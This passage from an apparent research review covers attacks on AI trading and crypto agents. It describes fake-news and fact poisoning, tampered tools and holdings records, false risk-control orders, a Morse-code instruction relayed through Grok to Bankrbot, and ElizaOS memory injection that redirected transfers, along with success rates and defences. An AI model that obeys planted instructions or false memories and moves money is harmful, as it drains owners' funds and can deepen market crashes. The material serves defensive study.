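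The financial results were less clear than the success rates. In a two-month replay of historical prices, an agent with $20,000 of buying power bought $16,000 to $17,000 of shares after each false report of good news. Repeated good-news attacks left agents an average of $1,309 better off than agents that weren't attacked, mainly because one stock rose sharply. Repeated bad-news attacks cost them an average of $309. An attacker in this experiment could therefore control the direction of the trades but not whether they made money. To profit reliably, the attacker would also need money and a broker, as Jakob had.

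### Larger models and teams of agents

Wang and Saxena ran five of their strongest attacks on GPT-4o, a larger model from the same family. Made-up indicators and coordinated sources stopped working entirely, because the real indicators in the input contradicted them. Fact poisoning, the most effective technique, still succeeded 93% of the time, since nothing in the input could contradict an invented arrest.

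GPT-5, a reasoning model, changed its decision in 45% of these tests, about the same as GPT-4o's 44%. It ignored the arrest and resignation reports for the two stocks it did not own, but not for the three it owned. With only five stocks and three runs each, the comparison is rough.

The models' decisions also depended heavily on how the false item appeared in the input. The main tests put it under a label that marked it as adversarial, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision in that case. When the same text appeared as an ordinary headline, Claude changed its decision 46% of the time, and three small models from OpenAI and Google changed theirs 60% to 72% of the time. A test that labels its attacks can therefore make a careful model look much safer than it would be with a real news feed.

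The models now on sale are newer. Robinhood's choices include GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.8, according to *睡着觉也能炒股*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Wang and Saxena tested none of these models, so their percentages may not apply to them. But even a much more capable model can't tell from a headline alone whether someone was arrested an hour ago.

Some trading systems divide the work among several agents. Wang and Saxena tested three such arrangements on eight stocks and compared them with a single agent, which changed its decision 75% of the time. In a chain, where a news analyst passes its findings to a risk reviewer and then to a trader, the rate was 28%. In a star, where three analysts report separately to an agent that combines their findings for the trader, it was 9%. In a debate, where three analysts exchange views for two rounds before a trader decides,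 it was 74%.

The false story still appeared in the analysts' output in every run. In the star, the combining agent compared it with the other analysts' assessments, so the trader received a hedged summary and usually did nothing. In the debate, the analysts began repeating the story to each other, which made it look like a consensus. The number of agents therefore mattered less than whether one of them checked the claim against other evidence before the trader saw it.

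### Attacks on other parts of a trading system

Two other experiments attacked more than the news. Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, divided trading agents into four components: market information, strategy, records of holdings, and the execution of trades. They replayed one October of prices for about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100 index and gave each agent $5,000. One agent was adaptive, meaning that the model chose which tools to use and when. The other was procedural and followed fixed steps. Their returns over the month were:

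| Attack | Adaptive agent | Procedural agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 0.9% to 1.0% |
| False news | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Reversed cues in the agent's prompt | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| False trades in its stored records | 1.9% | −0.2% |
| False reports of its current holdings | 9.8% | −61.0% |

The adaptive agent earned 11.6% when it read genuine news, which is the fairest baseline for judging the effect of false news. Against that baseline, false news lowered its return by about six percentage points. The procedural agent's result is hard to interpret because Yan and colleagues describe its 5.8% return under attack as close to its return without an attack, but elsewhere put the latter at about 1%. The test also lasted only one month, and the calculation left out trading costs.

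The procedural agent lost 61% because the attackers showed it the same positive holding every time it checked. It kept selling shares that it no longer had, which built up a growing short position in a rising market. The attackers always showed the adaptive agent a holding of zero, so it kept buying. It made money only because the stock went up.

Another test replaced the adaptive agent's data tool with one that returned false prices. These showed Microsoft and Apple shares falling by about 60%, and the agent spent 78% of its cash on them. The next day the false prices recovered, and the agent sold everything. On the third day it mistakenly counted Apple shares among its holdings.

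These attacks require access to the agent's data tools, prompt or records, which the attacker in *Fake News, Real Crashes* lacks. They are also easier to catch than false news. Ordinary code can compare the agent's record of its holdings with the broker's before each order, but there is no such record for checking a news story. Even without that comparison, a cap on short positions would have prevented the largest loss.

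Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, attacked the separate roles in a team of agents. They ran the agents on GPT-4.1 with data from January to March 2026 on Bitcoin and four large technology stocks, which gave 305 combinations of an asset and a day. Their definition of success was stricter than Wang and Saxena's. An attack succeeded only if it produced the particular decision the attacker wanted, on a day when the team would otherwise have decided differently.

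| Role attacked | Method | Success when the aim was to sell | Success when the aim was to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News analyst | False articles, one in ten | 22% | 19% |
| Social-media analyst | Instructions planted in one post in ten | 30% | 24% |
| Researcher | A changed prompt to argue for the attacker's choice | 42% | 53% |
| Trader | A changed prompt that reverses its aim | 18% | 14% |
| Risk manager | A false order suspending risk controls | 96% | 99% |

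The risk manager made the final decision in this design, so an attacker who controlled it could ignore everything the other agents concluded. Filling the news with false articles was far less effective, and the attack's success rate for buying reached only 31% even when four articles in five were false. This difference supports keeping the final check outside the language model, as the US market access rule does for brokers' financial limits.

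False articles did no better than planted instructions here, whereas Wang and Saxena found success rates of 62% for false news and 14% for planted instructions. The experiments used different models, numbers of agents and definitions of success, so it's hard to tell which difference matters. False news may have a large advantage mainly against a single agent with a firm policy, so an operator would be unwise to defend only against false news because of that result.

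Na and colleagues also tested majority voting among three analysts. False articles aimed at causing a sale succeeded less than 1% of the time, since the two honest analysts usually outvoted the deceived one. Articles aimed at causing a purchase succeeded 44% of the time, because on 45% of the relevant days at least one honest analyst already favoured buying and the attacker needed only one more vote. Deceiving two analysts raised that rate to 69%.

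Attacks on the risk manager nearly always changed its decision, but the typical successful attack left the value of a $100,000 portfolio unchanged, for example because the agent had no shares to sell. Sustained attacks did more damage. Over the three months, false articles that favoured buying cut the voting system's advantage over simply holding the assets from 12.3 percentage points to 0.3.

### Why a text filter cannot separate a good fake from real news

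Suppose a filter reads one report at a time and decides from its wording alone whether to block it. Its performance depends on the share of fake reports it blocks, P(block | fake), and the share of true reports it blocks, P(block | true). If each wording is equally common in fake and true reports of the same kind of event, the two rates must be equal, because the filter has no way to distinguish the reports. A filter that blocks half of the fake reports of arrests would also block half of the true ones.

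In practice the wording may differ a little, and the gap between the rates can then be no larger than the total variation distance between the two sets of reports. This distance is 0 when their wording has the same distribution and 1 when no wording appears in both. An attacker can reduce it by copying the style of real news, which language models do easily. In the credibility test, a named source and urgent tone made the false arrest report effective. These features are also normal in true reports, so a filter that removed reports containing them would hide real news from the agent.

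Checking a report's source, which such a filter cannot do, helps when an unknown account posts about an arrest. It would have failed against both hoaxes, because the AP tweet came from AP's real account and the Emulex release came through a real distributor. A digital signature would have the same weakness if an attacker controlled the account that signs, and Wang and Saxena note that even a valid signature proves only who published a claim.

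They therefore recommend judging a defence by both the attack success rate that remains and the share of genuine news it wrongly interferes with. Blocking all news would reduce the attack success rate to zero, but it would also leave the agent with nothing to trade on.

### What waiting for a second source costs

An independent second source could expose a false report, but it takes time to arrive, and an agent that trades on news gains its advantage by acting before the price adjusts. In 2013, an agent that waited five minutes for AP's denial would have avoided selling into the plunge, but if the reported explosions had been real, it would have sold after most of the fall.

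A simple model shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose that acting at once on a true report earns G, and that after a wait of w the agent earns only G·e^(−w/τ), where τ measures how slowly the market absorbs the news. Acting on a false report loses L. If a share p of reports is false and the wait exposes a share D of those, waiting pays when

p·D·L > (1 − p)·G·(1 − e^(−w/τ))

The left side is the loss that waiting avoids on false reports, and the right side is the gain it gives up on true ones. Most of that gain disappears early, so the first minute of waiting costs more than the fifth.

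For example, let G be $200, L $1,000 and τ two minutes (all invented figures). A five-minute wait that exposes 90% of false reports gives up about $184 on every true one, so it is worthwhile only if more than 17% of reports are false. A ten-second look at a news wire that exposes 60% of them gives up only $16 and is worthwhile if more than 2.6% are false. Because it is faster, the weaker check is better over a wide range of false-report rates.

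The value of τ is uncertain. Wang and Saxena say a news advantage lasts seconds to minutes, but their replay used daily prices and filled each order at the next market opening, so it did not measure how much an agent gains from speed. τ matters little to someone who buys shares to hold for years, because a five-minute wait costs them almost nothing. Robinhood's default setting also makes each order wait for the customer's approval. If that takes ten minutes, software can use the time to look for a second source without delaying the order further.

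Waiting for a second source helps only if that source is independent. Articles that repeat the Emulex release are not further evidence that it is true, just as 4,000 retweets of a single post don't confirm it. The star arrangement has a similar limit, since its three analysts all read the same feed. It also adds model calls before each trade, which use up some of the latency budget.

Wang and Saxena suggest letting an agent trade a small amount on an unconfirmed report and requiring stronger evidence for a larger trade. With $20,000 of buying power and a 10% cap on unconfirmed reports, the agent could trade $2,000 on a false story instead of about $16,000. It would also give up most, but not all, of its early gain on true reports. Ordinary code can enforce the cap, but something must first classify the report as confirmed or unconfirmed. Wang and Saxena expect operators to adopt this kind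 of limit early, but they have not tested how well it works.

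## A simulated market crash caused by trading agents

A false headline that fools one trading agent can fool every agent that reads the same feed. Wang and Saxena's news experiments tested one account at a time, in a replay where its orders did not affect prices. In a real market, a few hundred agents selling the same stock would push its price down, and other agents would react to the fall. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena simulated a market where this can happen. They also used their FARSIGHT rating scheme to check published trading agents for the controls that could prevent it.

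### The 2010 Flash Crash

The simulation takes its scale from the US market crash of 6 May 2010. That day, a trader started a large sell programme, a series of orders that sells a big position piece by piece. High-frequency traders bought from the programme, then resold to one another repeatedly. As prices swung more widely, buyers became scarcer and each sale moved the price further. The market fell about 9%, losing nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes, and recovered within the hour.

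Most participants were reacting reasonably to the prices they saw, but together their reactions turned a large sale into a crash. No attacker was involved. US exchanges later adopted the Limit Up-Limit Down rule, which pauses trading in a single stock after a sharp move.

### What 15 published designs leave out

Wang and Saxena screened 127 papers and kept the 15 that gave enough detail to rate an agent that can make trading decisions. Two raters scored each design on how it would foresee a crash, react to one, limit losses, recover and resist attackers. None of the 15 papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model, or an agent that both records where a news item came from and requires a second source before it trades.

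None of the seven designs with released code enforces a loss limit outside the model, and some lack controls that their papers describe. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the code contains neither. In TradingAgents, the model writes a stop-loss figure in its report, but no code acts on it. FinMem's developers disabled its cautious mode in the released prompt.

The code also has weaknesses an attacker could exploit. ContestTrade and FinRobot run model-written programs on the operator's computer without a sandbox. The same model takes in news and social-media posts, so an attacker who plants text in a post might get code to run on that computer. TradingAgents keeps a log of past decisions for the agent to learn from. The model can output the marker that separates log entries, so planted text could get it to add a fake past decision.

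These findings concern research prototypes. A poor rating means only that the paper doesn't mention a control, and a commercial product may have controls that the prototypes lack.

### How long trading agents take to decide

The table compares typical reaction times in several styles of trading with the time that TradingAgents needs.

| Trading style or agent | Time to react |
|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | Under 0.0001 seconds |
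| Algorithmic trading | Under 0.1 seconds |
| Trading within the day | About 1 second |
| Daily trading, or holding for several days | About 10 seconds |
| TradingAgents | Over 240 seconds |

The 240 seconds is the median of five runs with the smallest model TradingAgents supports and the shortest reasoning, so other settings would take longer. Much of the work is agents reading and answering each other, which 10 of the 15 designs require. A simpler agent that makes one model call, such as the one in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, can usually decide within seconds. That may be quick enough for daily trading but is far too slow for the faster styles.

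### How three models trade one position

Wang and Saxena first measured how language models trade, so that their simulated agents would be realistic. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, telling each model that it held 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil. Each prompt gave the model recent prices and its own profit or loss, and the model answered with one order to buy, sell or hold.

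Each test combined one of nine price changes over the previous five minutes, from −6% to +6%, with one of two positions, either just bought or already down 3%. Half of the tests also included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. Each model answered 324 times.

DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. Each sale covered all or nearly all of the 300 shares. Without the report, Luna never traded, while DeepSeek sold 89% of the time when the price had fallen 6% and the position was losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if it was losing money. A market of Luna agents could therefore start a crash after false news but would not deepen one that had another cause. DeepSeek agents could do both.

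Wang and Saxena also showed the models four real hoaxes. All three models sold every time on the false Emulex press release. DeepSeek and Gemini sold at least 90% of the time on the AP tweet and on a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna almost always held after those two, usually replying that the item needed confirmation. But it did not ask for confirmation of the Emulex release, and it usually sold on the unsourced report of an SEC investigation, so an operator could not rely on its caution.

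The AP test also shows how a well-known hoax can make a model look safer than it is. Wang and Saxena had changed "Barack Obama" to "the President" in the tweet, and Gemini sold 96% of the time. With the original name, it sold only 28% of the time, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. Gemini had apparently recognised the event, which would not help it with a new hoax.

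### How the simulated market works

The market trades one stock, worth $100 a share, for one hour in steps of a second. In each step,

change in price = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

Here λ is the price impact, the amount by which one share moves the price. It starts at $0.0004, so an order to sell 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. It can rise fivefold when the price has been volatile over the past minute, which imitates the shortage of buyers in 2010.

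Value traders pull the price back towards $100. For every dollar that the price is below $100, they buy 80 shares a second, and they sell in the same way when it is above. If other traders sell steadily, the price falls until the value traders are buying just as fast:

fall in dollars = shares sold per second / 80

Each agent holds 300 shares and makes a decision every 240 seconds, the time measured for TradingAgents. The agents' decisions are staggered. Each agent buys or sells as often as its model did in the tests, and it sells all its shares in one order. Wang and Saxena ran most settings 50 times and counted a price fall to at least 5% below $100 as a flash crash.

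Ten minutes into the hour, one of three shocks begins. One is the false report of an SEC investigation, which reaches about 14 in 15 agents. Another involves no attacker, only a programme that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes. The last is a larger programme, modelled on the 2010 flash crash, that sells 220,000 shares over five minutes. It is called the outside crash below because it starts without the agents.

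In a market without agents, these shocks lower the price by 0.1%, 2.6% and 9.2%. The formula nearly matches these figures for the two sell programmes. It gives a fall of $2.50 for selling 120,000 shares in 600 seconds, or 200 shares a second, and about $9.17 for selling 220,000 in 300 seconds.

### How a few hundred agents cause a crash

After the false report, 100 DeepSeek agents caused a flash crash in 2% of runs, 150 in 30%, 200 in 92%, and 300 or more in every run. The rates for Luna and Gemini were within eight percentage points of these.

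Wang and Saxena examined one run with 400 DeepSeek agents in detail. The price dropped to about $91 and recovered within minutes as the value traders bought, but many of the agents had already sold at the low prices. In runs with 400 agents, the agents' owners lost an average of 5.2% of their holdings. An attacker who had sold the stock short before posting the report could have profited without compromising any accounts.

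Those 400 agents hold 120,000 shares between them, the same number as in the smaller sell programme, which lowered the price by only 2.6%. The agents lower it further because they sell faster. The programme takes ten minutes, but each agent sells its whole position at its next decision, so all the orders arrive within four minutes. At that rate, about 470 shares a second, the formula gives a fall of $5.80. The simulated fall was deeper, at about 9.6%, probably because the orders came in uneven bursts and the price impact rose with each drop.

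Some agents also caused crashes without any false news. The smaller sell programme became a flash crash in 32% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and 94% with 300, because these agents sold once the falling price put them at a loss. It took far more Gemini agents, which bought some of the dip, to cause a crash. With 600 of them, one occurred in 58% of runs. The outside crash deepened from 9.2% to 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents and to 23.7% with 800. Luna agents had no effect on either sell programme.

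### What each control achieved

Wang and Saxena then added controls to the market, separately and together. The table gives the average of the deepest falls with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Controls | False report | Smaller sell programme | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast path | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
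| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Fast path, hard limits and second source | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The fast path froze new orders from the agents for ten minutes if the price fell by more than three standard deviations within 60 seconds. The standard deviation here measures how much the price normally varies over a minute in a calm market. The simulation's noise setting implies that a fall of very roughly 20 cents would trigger the freeze, so two agents selling close together could set it off.

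Freezing orders doesn't correct the false report, and agents that still treat it as true could resume selling when the freeze ends. But ten minutes may be long enough for someone to deny the report. It would have been enough for the AP tweet but not for the Emulex release.

The hard limits capped each agent at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full position. They used the broker's prices, so false text in the agent's input could not change the calculation. The limits kept the agents from deepening the outside crash. They were less effective against the false report, where 6% of runs still crashed because the agents sold before any of them had lost money.

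Requiring a second source prevented every crash from the false report, but only because the simulation assumed that no second source would confirm it. When the check failed for a random half of the 400 agents, those 200 were enough to crash the market in 88% of runs. The real hoaxes would have been harder to catch than this test suggests. Like the AP tweet and the Emulex release, the other two would probably have passed a check of the source's name, since they came from falsely verified accounts. Requiring a second source also doesn't help when agents react to prices instead of news.

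The exchange pause performed worst against the false report. The simulated rule, Limit Up-Limit Down, kept the price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stayed at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, the rule paused trading for five minutes. Trading never paused in the 300 runs with the false report and 200 or 400 agents, or in 1,500 runs with the real hoaxes.

The agents sold too gradually to trigger the pause. For example, if the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes, the five-minute average drops to $96.80. The lower limit is then $91.96, so the price is still just inside the band. If the same fall took one minute, the average would be $99.20 and the limit $94.24, and the rule would have stopped the price there. In the outside crash, the pause started about twice per run, but it only reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%.

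### Why stopping is safer than selling

A stop-loss that sells the position can protect a single investor, whose sale hardly moves the market. But when Wang and Saxena replaced the limit that stopped their agents from trading with a stop-loss at a 3% loss, 400 of 450 shocks caused the price to fall by more than half.

The agents had bought at similar prices, so a fall that triggered some of their stop-losses soon triggered the rest. Even at the lowest price impact, $0.0004 per share sold, the price falls by $48 if 400 agents sell 120,000 shares before anyone can buy. The fast path didn't help in the outside crash, which ended in collapse in all 150 runs, because the stop-loss sales bypassed the freeze. A designer who adds a freeze has to decide whether it also covers sales that other safety code triggers.

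A halt could leave investors holding a stock that deserves to fall. Wang and Saxena tested this with true bad news that lowered the stock's value by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who held. With the fast path and hard limits, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value. However, the simulated value fell only once. In a longer decline, with more bad news each hour, an investor unable to sell could lose more by waiting.

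### Why faster models made the crash deeper

Shortening the agents' four-minute response time, as a quicker model would, made the crash worse in the simulation. When 400 DeepSeek agents made decisions every two minutes instead of every four, the outside crash deepened from 17.3% to 24.6%, and with a decision every minute it reached 35.9%. The agents sold the same number of shares in less time, which left the value traders less time to buy them. With the fast path and hard limits, the fall returned to about 9.2% even at the fastest setting.

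This matters for the simpler agents that customers are likely to connect to brokerage accounts. The simulation changed how often agents decide, which differs from how long each decision takes. An agent that needs three seconds to decide but checks its holdings once an hour would spread its sales out. But if breaking news triggers thousands of such agents at once, their orders could arrive within seconds, a much harder case than the one-minute cycle.

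### What false halts cost

A sensitive trigger sometimes stops trading when nothing is wrong. In a calm hour, the fast path halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average, which at ten minutes per halt meant about six minutes without new orders. Raising the trigger from three standard deviations to five cut the rate to 0.2 halts an hour. With the higher trigger and the hard limits both in place, the deepest fall in each shock stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the deepest fall without agents.

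Gemini agents traded more in calm markets and so caused more false halts. At the sensitive setting, they caused 2.4 an hour, which stopped trading for about 24 minutes of each hour. The fast path and hard limits together reduced their trading from 9.8% of their holdings an hour to 4.1%. The 300-share cap seems to have caused much of this drop, since agents that already held 300 shares could not buy more. With a 600-share cap, they traded as much as they had without controls, and the hard limits worked about as well as they had with the lower cap.

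A firm that makes its money from quick trades would lose far more from these freezes than a long-term investor would, so it would probably want the looser trigger.

### How much the result depends on the setup

The central result held when Wang and Saxena repeated part of the experiment with Luna making live decisions for each agent, instead of reusing the models' earlier answers. Luna based these decisions on prices that its own sales had already moved. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents, the same number as before. Mixing the three models also made little difference, and the market crashed in 92% of runs with 200 agents.

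The number of agents needed to cause a crash depends much more on the market's depth. The simulated stock is thinly traded, since selling $12 million of it over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. In markets two, five and ten times as deep, the number of agents needed rose roughly in proportion. A market five times as deep crashed every time with 1,500 agents, about 1% of the agent accounts that Robinhood reported.

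That comparison may make the danger look closer than it is. Each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the same stock. If real agents held $3,000 each, ten times as many would have to sell to reach the same number of shares. Real accounts also spread their money over thousands of stocks. A popular stock might be held by that many agents, but it would probably also have far more buyers.

The agents' timing also affects how often the market crashes. When all the agents followed a four-minute cycle, starting at different moments, 400 agents crashed the market in every run after the false report. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed it in only 13% of runs, but 600 agents did so in 97%.

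Splitting sales into smaller orders had a similar effect. When each of 200 agents sold in two equal orders over its cycle, the crash rate after the false report fell from around 90% to between 13% and 17%. With four orders, it fell to zero. But with 400 agents, the market crashed every time, whether each agent used two orders or four.

Giving the agents different personalities was less reliable. Wang and Saxena told some to behave like patient savers or value investors and others like day traders or momentum traders, who buy rising stocks and sell falling ones. The savers and value investors kept their shares after the false report, so 200 DeepSeek agents caused a crash in only 4% of runs. Luna agents had previously ignored price falls, but with momentum traders among them, a group of 400 turned the smaller sell programme into a flash crash in every run.

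The simulation leaves out several features of a real market. Its value traders always know that the stock is worth $100 and never run out of money. Real buyers might wait to find out whether the SEC report was false, which would deepen the crash, or professional traders might spot the agents' mistake and buy sooner. The simulation also has only one stock, so it can't show a crash spreading to others. It strongly supports the claim that correlated selling by agents can overwhelm buyers, but its figures can't be used to predict how many agents would crash a particular stock.

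The results for the fast path also assume that every agent has one. If only half of 400 agents did, the other 200 could still start a crash, as happened when the second-source check failed for half the agents. An operator that installs a fast path protects its own customers from selling near the bottom, but cannot protect the market alone.

### What central bankers and legislators said in 2026

The Bank of England had raised the problem of correlated trading before AI agents became common in retail accounts. Its *Financial Stability in Focus* of April 2025 described how firms with advanced AI strategies might take similar positions and then act alike under stress. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee later asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets, according to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026).

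Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June speech *Agents of change* that agents responding in the same way to the same triggers could amplify volatility. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of agents lead to herding. Breeden suggested that this work could also consider market-wide controls such as circuit breakers or kill switches. Wang and Saxena cite the speech as a warning that agents could trigger a market meltdown, but Breeden mentioned a meltdown only as a possibility that such controls might have to address.

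Breeden also said that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. In November, professional traders agreed that agents doing their jobs were some way off (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, Risk.net). So for now, the conditions in the simulation are more likely to arise among retail customers' agents than on professional trading desks.

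By November, the Bank of England had grown more concerned, and its committee wrote in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of interacting agents. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, a committee member, warned that trading agents could also collude and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. The simulation does not model a loss of willing buyers and sellers, because its value traders never withdraw.

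In their June letter, Foster and Sherman asked the US SEC whether it had studied herding among agents with similar training data or goals. They also asked whether it had assessed the risk of agents acting on manipulated information or social-media rumours, and whether it had required safeguards such as limits on funding, positions and order sizes. Most such limits would have allowed the simulated agents' sales, and their list of possible safeguards did not include a halt covering many accounts at once.

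## Crypto agents that lost money: transfers that cannot be reversed

A bank can sometimes recall a payment, and a stock exchange can cancel some clearly mistaken trades. On a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, nobody can do either. Once software with the right secret key signs a transfer and the network adds it to the ledger, whoever controls the receiving address has the money. An AI agent that can use such a key can permanently lose its owner's money with a single transfer.

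More owners are letting their agents transfer crypto. OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026) describes a kit that lets agents make real transactions on more than 25 blockchains, under rules the user sets. The losses described below are tiny compared with Knight Capital's. None of the transfers behind them was urgent, so even a slow check could have stopped them with almost no downside.

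### How quickly a transfer becomes final

A transfer is final once the network can no longer drop it from the ledger. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, this takes about 16 minutes on average, according to *Protocol Consensus*. On the Solana network, it used to take 12.8 seconds. Singh's *Solana Alpenglow* puts the time at 150 milliseconds after an upgrade. RPC Fast's *Solana Alpenglow is live* (2026) reports that the upgrade took effect on 21 October 2026.

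Once an Ethereum transfer has entered a block, the sender can't withdraw it, even though it takes 16 minutes to become final. The sender can try to replace a transfer while it is still waiting to enter a block, but Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so the chance usually passes before a person has noticed anything.

If a thief sends stolen coins to an exchange that waits until deposits are final before crediting them, the victim has a few minutes to ask the exchange to freeze the coins. BlockEden.xyz (2026) describes a new rule that would let services treat an Ethereum transfer as safe after about 13 seconds, which would remove most of that time. Some issuers of dollar-backed tokens can also freeze them, but a thief can swap the tokens for another asset in a single transaction.

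Trading bots can react within one block because they watch transfers that are still waiting to be added to one. In July 2023, attackers were draining money from Curve, a crypto exchange that runs as code on Ethereum. A trader's bot got a transaction in before theirs and took $5.4 million that they were trying to steal, according to Fortune (2023). Curve recovered that money only because the trader chose to return it.

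### AIXBT: an attacker in the control panel

AIXBT is an AI agent that comments on crypto markets on X. On 18 March 2025 it sent an attacker about 55 ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency), worth roughly $100,000. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) gives two explanations. The agent's maintainer, known as 0rxbt, said that someone had broken into its control panel and that the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation". But the agent sent the money after two "malicious replies", and according to The Block, the attacker had apparently prompted the transfer through social-media posts. Both could be true if the attacker used the control panel to feed the replies to the agent.

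The maintainer paused the panel, changed servers and moved the keys. These steps protected whatever was left, but The Block reports no recovery of the 55 ETH. The money came from what AIXBT called its "simulation wallet", which it used to build model portfolios. An agent that only needs to demonstrate trades could simulate them without real money.

If 0rxbt is right, the attacker got in through an interface that the agent's operators trusted, so a filter on public posts would not have stopped the theft. A spending limit would have helped only if the attacker could not raise it from that interface.

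### Lobstar Wilde: a small gift that became 52 million tokens

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent named Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 and an X account. Strangers created a cryptocurrency in its name and sent the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of this token and gave it to people who begged for money on X.

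*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which Pash wrote under the name pashpashpash, explains what happened next. The agent's software normally prompts it to save important facts to disk before shortening a long conversation. This time the conversation crashed because a tool call's name exceeded a 200-character limit, and the agent got no prompt to save. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old messages. The agent relearned its habit of giving tokens away but did not learn that it already owned 52 million of them.

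On 22 February a stranger asked the agent for 4 SOL (Solana's currency, worth about $320) to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 of tokens, then checked its balance. It mistook the full balance of 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent them all to the stranger. Pash first suspected a prompt injection but concluded that the transfer was a plain error.

Estimates of the loss vary because the token was hard to sell in bulk. Pash put it at $450,000, while the agent's figure was about $250,000, according to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026). SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* values the tokens at $441,000 but reports that the recipient sold them within about 15 minutes for around $40,000. The lower figure is probably closer to what Pash could have raised by selling them at once. The publicity then brought in so much trading revenue that the wallet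 soon held more than $300,000, and some traders suspected a stunt.

Ordinary code could have prevented this error by recording the balance before and after each purchase and allowing the agent to give away only the difference. A cap of $500 per gift would also have prevented it without blocking the usual gifts.

### Bankrbot: a payment order in Morse code

Bankrbot is an agent that carries out crypto transactions when users ask for them in plain language, including in posts on X. Its operator, Bankr, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. Grok, the chatbot on X, got a wallet this way.

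On 4 May 2026 an attacker posted a message to Grok in Morse code. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack from posts on X, because the original message had disappeared. The attacker had reportedly prepared by using a membership token in Grok's wallet to expand what the wallet could do. Grok apparently decoded the message and posted the result, which tagged Bankrbot and contained an instruction to send 3 billion DRB tokens. Bankrbot treated Grok's post as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens to the attacker.

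The tokens were worth between $155,000 and $200,000. Bankr's developer said that 80% of the funds were returned and that the rest would be discussed with the DRB community. Some reports described the retained part as an informal reward for finding the flaw. As with Curve, recovery depended on the holder's willingness to return the money.

An earlier version of Bankrbot ignored all replies from Grok to prevent this kind of attack. The developer said the block was left out when the agent was rewritten. Knight Capital's engineers had made a similar mistake when they moved the counter that kept Power Peg under control. Bankr has since added a stronger block on Grok, but another chatbot that repeats strangers' text in public could still pass on the same kind of order.

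### False memories in ElizaOS

In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested how an attacker could redirect transfers without breaking into anything. They used ElizaOS, a framework for building crypto agents, whose bots managed more than $25 million in total at the time.

Patlan and colleagues started with a simple prompt injection. They gave an agent an X account and a wallet, then replied to one of its posts asking it to send 0.001 ETH to "my other account". The agent sent the money, first on a test network and then on the real one. They stopped this attack by marking replies as outside data and telling the model not to follow instructions in them.

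The defence failed when they attacked the agent's memory. ElizaOS kept the conversations of all its users, on every platform, in one database. The attack worked as follows:

1. On the chat platform Discord, the attacker sent a message containing a fake conversation history, written in the format that ElizaOS used for its own records. The history told the agent to send future transfers to the attacker's address.
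2. The message ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message.
3. Later, another user asked the agent on X to transfer some ETH. The agent retrieved the fake history with its other memories and sent the ETH to the attacker.

The user's request was genuine, so a filter on incoming requests would not have flagged it. This test used valueless coins on a test network. Genuine memories could also create a risk. When the owner had recently made a real transfer through another channel, no prompt-based defence on X stopped a malicious request, apparently because the model treated it as another such transfer.

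Patlan and colleagues then tested this on a larger scale, with 135 crypto tasks and 564 attacks. They compared the models' default prompt with one that included a warning about attacks and one that required the agent to ask the user before any transaction. The table shows the trading results for two of the four models.

| Model and prompt | Normal tasks completed | Prompt injection succeeded | False memory succeeded |
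|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 87% | 75% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, warning | 91% | 22% | 74% |
| GPT-4o, ask first | 14% | 4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, default | 95% | 0.8% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, warning | 94% | 0.3% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, ask first | 78% | 0.2% | 36% |

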